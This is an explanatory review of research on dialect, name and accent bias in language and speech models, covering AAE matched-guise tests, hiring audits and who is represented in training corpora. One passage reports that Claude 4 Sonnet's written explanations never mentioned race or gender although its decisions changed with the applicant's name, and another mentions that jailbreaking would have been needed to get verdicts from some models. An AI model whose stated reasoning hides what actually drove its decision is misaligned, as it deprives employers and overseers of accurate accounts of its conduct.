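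Dunlap and McCoy read samples of the output and found stories about absent fathers, gangs, and young people who escaped poverty through basketball or the army. These themes were common in the interviews but rare in the tweets. Only the interview prompt described the speaker as African American, so the stereotypes may have come mostly from that description rather than from the dialect. The interviews were also longer, which may have left more room for stereotypes. The models' stories were still upbeat. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of a sentence was 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for people. Dunlap and McCoy describe these stories as melodrama, in which hardship leads to an uplifting lesson.

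### Do models correct AAE?

The main experiments in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measure whether a model prefers a Mainstream continuation after an AAE opening, which is narrower than the rewriting of users' text that the title suggests. The researchers split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. For example, the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" could continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". All six models had lower perplexity for the Mainstream continuation, even after an AAE opening. Negative concord was associated with the strongest preference in every model.

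Some of this may be a preference for machine-written text. A person wrote each AAE continuation, probably on a phone, while Gemini wrote each Mainstream one, and language models tend to assign high probability to one another's tidy sentences. The researchers already had a suitable control, the AAE that Gemini produced by back-translation. If models still preferred Mainstream US English to this machine-written AAE, the evidence for dialect bias would be much stronger.

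In a second test, the models saw both continuations and picked the one they judged better. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the Mainstream version 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time, so not every model preferred the Mainstream version. Gemma 3's preference did not hold on the 2,000 pairs set aside for a later experiment, where it chose AAE only 43% of the time. If those pairs were a random sample, the 20-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

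Three members of the research team who were native speakers of AAE checked whether 2,000 of the translated examples had kept their meaning and sentiment and whether the AAE sounded natural. All three gave the same answer about meaning for 91.3% of the examples, a figure that includes any translations they all judged unfaithful. They agreed less often about whether the back-translated AAE sounded natural (79.6%). Software that counts features, like Dunlap and McCoy's, can't judge naturalness, because a sentence can contain the right features and still sound wrong.

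The researchers also tried to reduce the bias with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs. They gave each model both versions of 7,000 tweets, averaged the difference between the resulting internal states, and added a multiple of that average as the model generated text. With steering, the models picked the AAE continuation for 50–66% of AAE openings, up from 30–44%. The same speakers then compared steered and ordinary continuations that the models had written freely for 200 openings, without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered version the better match to the dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary version in 10%. They also flagged 35% of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5% of the steered ones.

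*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* treats a continuation in the same dialect as the ideal. This is sensible when a model is completing or editing someone's own writing, and the paper cites research by Basoah and colleagues (2025) in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. But a chatbot shouldn't necessarily reply in AAE to everyone who writes in it. The paper also cites Sandoval and colleagues (2025), whose Black participants wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. Automatic imitation would take that choice away, and if a third of it sounds exaggerated, many users probably wouldn't want it. Dunlap and McCoy leave open whether developers should build models that reproduce AAE at all, given the concern that companies profit from Black speech without credit or payment.

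### The matched-guise test

A model can understand AAE and still draw conclusions about the person who wrote it. Since the 1960s, linguists have used the matched-guise test to study how people judge speakers by their language or dialect. They play recordings of the same content in two languages or dialects and ask listeners to rate the speakers. Because the content is the same, differences in the ratings reveal listeners' attitudes to the languages or dialects.

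Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to language models. They began with 2,019 AAE tweets and their translations into Mainstream US English. One tweet contains "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be", which never mentions race, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of a list of adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective x is

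association with AAE = (1/n) × Σ log( P(x | AAE version) / P(x | Mainstream version) )

where n is the number of pairs. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.5% after the AAE version and 0.4% after the translation, that pair contributes log 1.25, or about 0.22. A positive average means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE. The wording of a prompt can change such probabilities unpredictably, so Hofmann and colleagues averaged over several wordings. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets in the two varieties, and the results were broadly the same.

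The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies from 1933 onwards in which Americans picked the traits they thought typical of various groups. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models and, for comparison, also asked the models about Black people directly. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five strongest associations in each case.

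| Model | With "Black" in the prompt | With AAE text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
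| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The contrast is sharpest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models here trained on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with AAE covert racism, and compare the models to people who express no prejudice in surveys but still avoid Black neighbourhoods.

The lists show only the order of the adjectives, so they make the effect look larger than it is. Hofmann and colleagues also measured its strength by comparing the average score of the stereotypes Americans held in 1933 with that of the other adjectives. For GPT-3.5 the difference was 0.187, which means that switching to AAE raised the probability of the stereotyped adjectives by about a fifth relative to the rest. The effect is consistent, but "lazy" may remain an unlikely next word after either version.

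The paper's most quoted claim, that these stereotypes are more negative than any researchers have ever recorded in people, compares results from two different tasks. People in the Princeton studies chose words to describe a group that the researchers named, while the models' lists rank words by how much their probability rises when the dialect changes. A fair comparison would give people the same tweets that the models were given.

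### Training, size and consequences

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, with GPT-3, which was not. They scored each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). When the prompt named Black people, the score rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, according to the preprint. When the prompt contained AAE text, the score moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. The feedback seems to have changed how the model described Black people without changing how it described people who write in AAE. The gap widened because the descriptions of Black people improved, and the study offers no firm evidence that feedback made the judgments of AAE worse. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to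 treat AAE and Mainstream US English equally. The reward models used in such training may even favour Mainstream US English, a possibility that Mire, Aysola and colleagues examine in *Rejected Dialects*.

Larger models had lower perplexity on AAE text but stronger stereotypes about its writers. Better comprehension is therefore no guarantee of fairer judgment.

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The jobs that models associated most with AAE included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Those they associated least with it included psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have less prestige, but the association explained only 19% of the variation in prestige. A typical difference in association between two jobs (0.053) corresponded to about 0.4 points on a nine-point prestige scale.

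Hofmann and colleagues also simulated trials in which the only evidence was a tweet unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in Mainstream US English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the sentence was either life or death, the models chose death for 27.7% of AAE writers and 22.8% of Mainstream US English writers. The differences between the groups are more meaningful than the rates themselves, because the researchers adjusted each probability for how likely the model was to produce the word for that verdict or sentence without any tweet. The 62.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot would convict that share of people on no evidence.

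### Race or prestige?

Research on newer models has found similar bias, though not always in the same pattern. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested which adjectives models associated with dialect speakers and what decisions they made about them, and found bias against dialect speakers in every model on both tasks. But naming the group increased the bias more than using the dialect did, the reverse of the result for African American English. This is probably because developers have trained models to avoid insulting Black people but have paid little attention to prejudice against groups such as Bavarians.

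The German result also raises the question of whether models respond to AAE because it suggests that the writer is Black or because it is a low-prestige way of writing. Comparing AAE only with Mainstream US English can't separate the two, so Abdullah and Orji designed a 2026 study that could. Abdullah explains in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that they gave ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same sentences in Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin.

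Including Nigerian Standard English helps separate the effects of race and prestige, because it is a standard variety whose speakers are mostly Black. If models respond to race, they should rate its writers less favorably than writers of Standard American English. If they respond to prestige, they should rate writers of the two standard varieties similarly and writers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin less favorably.

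According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the study used 260 groups of sentences and three housing decisions: whether to accept the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Abdullah and Orji chose these decisions to see whether bias changes as the relationship gets closer. For each case, they measured how strongly a model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "unstable", producing more than half a million scores. The 260 groups, four varieties, three decisions and ten models make 31,200 combinations, with at least 16 scores each on average. Because the scores are far from independent, the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of sentence groups and models than on the number of scores.

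The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes, as Dalhousie News reports, but that finding alone fits either explanation. Even the comparison with Nigerian Standard English needs care. In writing, it can look much like British English, so a model may judge the writers favourably because it did not identify them as Nigerian. Harsh judgments may be a reaction to foreignness instead of race.

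Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English, a low-prestige variety with mostly white speakers, and concluded that a general bias against dialects could not explain the stereotypes the models associated with AAE. This suggests that race plays some part, at least in the models they tested.

### From adjectives to decisions

Orji argues that the four versions of a sentence mean the same thing, so any difference in the model's response must come from the dialect. This follows only if the versions match in everything else. In the tweet about bad dreams, the AAE version also has "cus" and "feelin" where the translation has "because" and "feel". Many white teenagers write "cus" too, so a model may be reacting to informality. Hofmann and colleagues addressed this by testing eight features of AAE separately, including habitual "be" and the absence of "is". Each feature evoked the stereotypes,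 but to very different degrees. They also found that text with random errors didn't produce the same pattern.

Another objection is that translated dialect can read unnaturally, particularly when software produces it by applying rules to standard sentences. The AAE in the main test by Hofmann and colleagues avoids this problem because it comes from tweets people wrote, but the standard English translations may sound stiff. Studies that use artificial AAE probably underestimate the dialect's effects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two studies from 2025 in which synthetic AAE produced smaller effects than the real dialect.

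The unpaired tweets avoid translation, but they mix dialect with topic. If people who write in AAE tweet more about music, a model might link them to singing because of the topic, not the dialect. This makes the unpaired test poor evidence about grammar. It is still relevant to an employer who scans applicants' posts, because real applicants write about different things. The paired and unpaired results agree, which is reassuring because the two tests have different weaknesses.

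The hardest objection to answer is that these tests force models to choose. A chatbot asked to judge a writer from one tweet may reply that it can't tell. Hofmann and colleagues chose not to have models write out their verdicts partly because some would have needed jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to get around their safety training. Those models might have refused an ordinary request for a verdict. Abdullah makes a related point to Smith, that the bias lies in the probabilities and ordinary testing of a model's answers won't catch it. But a small shift in probability may never change an answer, which limits what the tests can predict.

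A difference of this size could still matter in software that uses the probabilities directly, for instance to rank tenants by how "reliable" they are. Such software would usually have other information too, such as an applicant's income and references. That information might outweigh the difference, or the difference might decide between two similar applicants. The simulated criminal trials can't show how much dialect would matter alongside other information, because Hofmann and colleagues gave the models no evidence except the tweet, to isolate the effect of dialect. Researchers could find out by giving models complete applications that differ only in the dialect of the covering letter.

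## Do models judge people differently when only the name or the voice changes?

Changing only the name or voice often changes how models judge people, but studies disagree about who benefits. Systems that rank CVs by their similarity to a job advert have favoured white men's names over Black men's. Most of the tested chatbots from 2024 or later treat the names alike or slightly favour Black and female applicants when deciding whom to interview. Some of them still suggest lower pay for women. Models that take in speech can also answer differently depending on the speaker's accent, but accent doesn't reliably indicate race.

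### The paired audit

Most of this evidence comes from paired audits, in which a researcher compares what happens to two CVs that are identical except for the name. Any consistent difference must therefore come from the name.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent invented CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* puts at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) notes that a better CV helped white applicants substantially but brought Black applicants no comparable gain. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger experiment,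 which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American firms and found a gap of roughly 2 percentage points.

An audit of a language model replaces the employer with a prompt. If the model answers yes or no for each applicant, the gap depends only on the pairs in which the two copies get different answers:

gap = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and n is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports b = 953 and c = 443 out of 24,024 pairs, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer.

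A name is only a proxy for race or gender, so an audit can't show which of the name's associations changed the outcome. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that names also suggest education, income and citizenship. Names suggest age too, because naming fashions change. Researchers sometimes add pronouns or membership of a Black students' society to make the intended signal clearer. This helps, but it also gives the model something besides race or gender to react to.

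### Ranking CVs by similarity

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn a whole document into a vector, much as older programs did with single words. A recruiter's software can then pick the CVs whose vectors are closest to that of the job advert, without the model answering any questions about the applicants.

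Wilson and Caliskan tested three such models, all built on the language model Mistral-7B, on 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave the CVs 120 first names typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job description, they selected the closest 10% of CVs, then tested whether each group had its fair share of the selected CVs. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison had 27 tests.

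White names got significantly more than their share of the places in 85.1% of the tests, and Black names did in 8.6%. Men's names did in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%. These are percentages of tests, not of applicants, and they count every significant difference equally, whatever its size.

The results look different when race and gender are combined.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
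|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

Black men did worst by a wide margin. Within each race in the table, the models favoured women in more tests than they favoured men, which is hard to reconcile with the overall preference for men's names. The size of the gaps would help explain this, but the percentages don't measure it.

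The racial result also depends on how common the names are. In the main experiment, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with the models favouring Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

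The first experiment is probably closer to what would happen with real applications, where Black applicants more often have names that are rare in the training text. The second is a better test of whether the models respond to race itself, though an imperfect one, because the rarer white names include Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older applicant.

### Chatbots that favour women and Black applicants

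Conversational models have produced quite different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 of them, released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to invite applicants for entry-level jobs at large American firms to a phone interview. The table gives the results for five of the models in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white applicants or men, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black applicants or women.

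| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names or men. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The largest racial gap was 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants (Llama 3.1 8B), and the largest gender gap was 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku). The paper describes a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is its only model from 2023, and one model is not enough to establish how a generation behaved.

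*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps when the prompts were more realistic. The study used CVs from information technology, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate. This instruction kept the gaps very small in a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap in favor of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

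Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white applicants and women over men.

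The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks found 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. An employer checking the explanations one at a time would have had no reason to object to any of them.

A CV can signal race even without a name. In another experiment, nameless CVs mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. College names also signal prestige, but race seems to have played a part. The preference shrank greatly when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the models' internal pattern that distinguished Black from white applicants in other text.

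Gender showed a similar pattern. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two different CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Over 30,690 choices in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between the sexes.

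The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, regardless of the name on it. Rozado balanced the order, so this doesn't explain the preference for women. But it suggests that the models had little basis for choosing between such similar candidates.

Other audits found little or no bias. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Veldanda and colleagues detected no racial or gender bias in a few models in 2023, although their CVs also differed in education and experience, which would make a small gap harder to see. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also reports a null result. Keita and colleagues summarise a mixed result from An and colleagues (2025), in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

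### What could reverse the direction?

The obvious explanation is later training, in which developers teach chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. This may have gone beyond removing a preference for white men and created a small preference the other way. The timing is consistent with this, and in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* the models that favoured Black names more also tended to favour women more, as one would expect if both preferences came from the same training. But auditors have tested only the finished models. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give the same CVs to one model before and after each stage of its training.

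Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases in Meta's description of its culture about welcoming people from all backgrounds, and the preference stayed about as large. This rules out the explanation that the models favoured minorities because they took those phrases as a request to do so.

The difference between retrieval and conversation could also matter. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models had learned to place matching documents close together. This involves no decision about a person, so it leaves little for an instruction against discrimination to change. Comparing their study with the chatbot audits doesn't isolate this factor, because the names and CVs differed too. One of the three embedding models, GritLM, can also generate text, so giving it the same applications in both modes would isolate the factor much better.

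However, some recent conversational models tend to favour men. The Register (2025) reported on a study that gave six mid-sized open models 332,044 Indian job adverts and had them choose between an equally qualified man and woman. The models, which included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, tended to choose the man, so release date alone doesn't determine which gender a model favours.

The wording of the job advert may explain some of the disagreement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small open models job adverts in different styles. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, while words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed the penalty. The job titles changed along with the wording, such as from Regional Director to Patient Care Coordinator, so stereotypes about the jobs may account for part of the effect. Their test of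 race kept the titles the same, and adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white, compared with adverts that stressed equal opportunity.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's race or gender instead of implying it with a name. American CVs rarely do this, so the gaps they found may be larger than a name would produce. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, also suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions.

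The size of a gap depends partly on whether a model scores applicants separately or has to choose between them. When the models Rozado tested scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average was negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. A forced choice can magnify such a difference. If a model rates a man at 8.0 and an equally qualified woman at 8.1, few employers would care about the difference, but a model that always picks the higher score will pick the woman every time. Rozado's 56.9% therefore applies to closely matched candidates and would probably shrink if one were clearly better.

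The direction of a model's gender bias can depend on what it is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, yet recommended paying them less. Keita and colleagues found the same kind of pay gap with five models and 2,484 CVs. Each model estimated salaries both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. Estimates for men were 1% to 3% higher in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

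Names explain only part of that gap, because the CVs also described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested the two effects separately, using 300 CVs and four models. Changing only the name, title and pronouns raised men's estimates in three models when they acted as a recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. The descriptive words raised men's estimates in every case.

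Both Rozado's study and this one tested GPT-4o-mini. The model chose women more often than men in Rozado's study, but in this one, when acting as a recruiter, it gave men $899 more in pay on average. An employer who audited only the model's interview decisions would conclude that it favours women and miss the difference in pay.

Comparing two names can also hide the effect of having a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs with no name. Adding either a man's or a woman's name lowered one Gemini model's score for an underqualified candidate and raised one Claude model's score for a well-qualified candidate. Comparing only the men's and women's scores could miss both effects.

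### What do people do with a biased recommendation?

Employers usually keep a person in the hiring process, partly because they hope a recruiter will notice when the software is unfair. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of 528 people in the United States. The University of Washington announced the results that November in *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

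Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Names and membership of student and heritage groups signalled race. The researchers also gave participants recommendations, which they said came from an AI system but had written themselves. Some were balanced, some were moderately biased, and some recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other. The moderate bias either matched the bias of the three embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study or reversed it.

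Participants had to choose three of the four qualified men, so they always chose two of one race and one of the other. The table shows how often they chose two white men for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendation | Chose two white men |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favours white men | 75% |
| Recommends only white men | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other men | 25% |
| Recommends only the other men | 9% |

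Readers could easily mistake the study's headline figure, 90%, for the share of recommendations that people followed. Even in the trials that make up the 90%, participants had to choose at least one man who wasn't white. With no recommendation, each qualified man had about a 75% chance of selection, whatever his race. When the system recommended only white men, the figures imply that their chance rose to 95% and the other qualified men's fell to 55%, which is still a large loss for people with equally good CVs.

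Participants followed the bias in both directions, so the recommendations weren't simply making them feel free to act on their own preferences. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only candidates who weren't white.

The design made the recommendations unusually influential. The researchers had matched the four qualified CVs for quality, so participants had little else to help them choose and, as far as they knew, no reason to suspect a bias. The participants came from an online panel and would never work with the people they picked. The experiment shows that a human check won't reliably catch a bias between similar candidates, but not that a recruiter would follow a software recommendation to reject a clearly better applicant.

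Participants who took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before choosing appeared about 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

### When only the voice changes

Researchers can run a similar audit with speech by changing the accent while keeping the words the same. They can use a synthetic voice or record people with different accents reading the same text.

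A model may give a speaker a lower score because it transcribed the words incorrectly, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the model judged the accent. If it transcribed the words correctly and still gave a lower score, better transcription alone would not remove the difference.

The effect of an accent seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people to measure how much models' answers varied with the speaker's accent. On one set of 24 speakers, the answers varied most when the models gave advice (a score of 8.25) and least when they reviewed candidates (1.97). In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), one model's answers scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness with a Southern British accent, which fared best, than with an Eastern European accent, which fared worst. For another model, the gap between the best and worst accents was only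 0.14. The answers were about equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, so a speaker with an Eastern European accent might get worse advice and be unable to tell from its tone.

Some studies found weaker effects of names and voices. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* reports that nine audio models were fairly robust to differences between speakers and much more sensitive to the language and the order of the answer options. The models Rozado tested also reacted more to the order of the CVs than to the names.

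None of these accent results measures racial bias, because an accent reflects where people learned a language and which other languages they speak. Many people with Eastern European accents are white, and a Black Londoner may have the same Southern British accent as a white neighbour. Nationality doesn't indicate race either, since people of any race can be British or American. A lower score for a foreign accent may still be unfair, and in hiring it may amount to discrimination by national origin. But it doesn't show how the model would treat a Black American, and equal scores for several national accents wouldn't rule out lower scores for African American English (AAE).

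Kim, Yoo and colleagues studied race more directly in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*. They paired the same recording of a native speaker with different faces, in English and in Korean, and asked models to judge the speaker's command of the language. Since the audio is identical, any change in the score has to come from the face. The effect differed between the English and Korean settings.

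### How large are the differences?

For race, the simplest yes-or-no audits of chatbots from 2024 or later found gaps of 0 to 3 percentage points, mostly in favour of Black applicants. Human employers show a gap of about the same size in favour of white applicants. With 1,000 applicants from each group, a 3-point gap means 30 more interviews for one group. More detailed prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points. Wilson and Caliskan's results for CV ranking show the opposite bias, against Black men in particular, but their percentages can't be converted into a number of lost interviews.

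Recent chatbots usually favour women when deciding whom to interview and men when estimating pay, with gaps of a few per cent in each case. The six open models that favoured men for Indian jobs are an exception. An employer can't rely on a published audit of a different prompt, because a small change to the advert or the question may change who benefits.

These experiments all used invented or altered applications. Evidence about real applicants may come from the courts. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

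## Whose words are collected for training, and whose are filtered out?

Text that resembles African American English (AAE) is very rare in the pretraining corpora that researchers have been able to examine. Few people publish it on web pages, and filters tend to remove it more often than other text. Men write more of the usual sources of training text than women do and appear in them far more often, but some filters remove more mentions of women and others remove more mentions of men.

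### Who writes the usual sources, and about whom?

Many developers treat Wikipedia, books and news as models of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviewed evidence on who writes them. Wikipedia has long had a shortage of women editors. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but only 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. A 2020 study found that 5% of people in American publishing were Black. OpenAI chose the web pages for GPT-2 by following links from popular Reddit posts, and 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men.

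These figures are old, but much of the text is old too. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 92% of the pages in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl, date from 2011 to 2019. Their bigger weakness is that the make-up of a workforce doesn't show who wrote how much of the text. This matters most where a few organisations supply most of the text. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of the GPT-2 collection, 1% of websites supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supply the most.

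Organisations also run most ordinary websites. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million sites that have a page describing their creator, and classified three-quarters of them as belonging to organisations. The other 2.6 million belong to individuals, whose descriptions often give an occupation. Lucy and colleagues chose not to measure race or gender, because people state them less often on such pages and guessing would introduce errors. The largest study of who writes the web therefore can't show what share of the writers are women or Black.

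More is known about the people web pages mention. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) used software to find people's names in five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, then looked the names up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. An average sample had about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify, and 21% of those mentions were of women. This figure covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and Wikidata has entries for more men than women. Gururangan and colleagues report that seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are American presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

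Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that 16% of the mentions were of people they call post-colonial. This group combines people from formerly colonised countries with minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, so the 16% is not a figure for any one race.

### Who speaks in speech corpora?

Makers of speech corpora can ask speakers about themselves, but two of the best-known English corpora record gender and not race. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* notes that LibriSpeech, a corpus of people reading from books, is balanced between women and men according to its makers. *Mind the data gap(s)* (Markl, 2022) describes Switchboard-2, a collection of American telephone calls from the late 1990s in which slightly more than half of the speakers were women and most were students. Without a record of race, nobody can tell from the documentation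 how many Black speakers a recogniser has learned from.

Anyone with a microphone can contribute to Common Voice, but it has far more speakers who say they are men than women. In its 2021 English release, according to Markl, 45% of speakers said they were men, 15% said they were women, and 40% had no usable label. Half of the recordings had no accent label. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) used a later release with 98,579 speakers but kept only about 11,000 of them, partly because so many had not stated their age or gender. Men made up 80% of the speakers it kept, though their share in the full release could be different.

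Women can be the majority in a large collection. *VAANI* (2026) reports that they make up 52.8% of the 158,441 speakers enrolled in India's VAANI project. Smaller corpora may have more men or more women. The training sample that *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) drew from the translation corpus MuST-C had 883 men and 534 women. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) recorded 102 women and 54 men, and the imbalance was especially strong among speakers of African American English, so a recogniser's score on that group partly reflects gender.

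A dataset's apparent gender balance also depends on whether researchers count speakers or recordings. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that 98% of speakers in the Pashto collection did not state their gender. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) counted recordings instead, and found that 42% had no gender label and a large majority of the rest were labelled female. A few women who stated their gender may have made many of the recordings. When the researchers listened to 300 of the unlabelled recordings, many of the voices sounded male.

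*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audited six English speech datasets and found that transgender and non-binary speakers made up between 0% and 1.4% of each. Release 22.0 of Common Voice offers labels for both groups, but none of its 94,911 speakers had either one. The labels themselves may partly explain this. An earlier release had a category called "other", which between 8 and 86 people chose, depending on the language. The current list also makes a transgender woman choose between "female" and "transgender".

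The 0.8% in one of the other datasets is a single person. The largest group, in Meta's Casual Conversations collection, has about 80 people. By Herron and colleagues' formula for speech tests, 80 speakers would be enough to detect a gap of about 7 points in word error rate, but only if researchers treat transgender men, transgender women and non-binary people as one group. Meta also recorded some non-binary speakers for Fair-Speech but left them out because there were too few.

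Recruiting more people is harder than adding a label. Voices are difficult to anonymise, and a labelled collection could help someone build software that guesses who is gay or transgender. Sheppard and colleagues describe a corpus of 14 gender-diverse speakers. Its makers recruited through friends and social media, and they release the recordings only after a meeting about their intended use. This approach protects the speakers, but it seems unlikely to produce the thousands of hours of speech that developers want for training.

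### What a blocklist removed from C4

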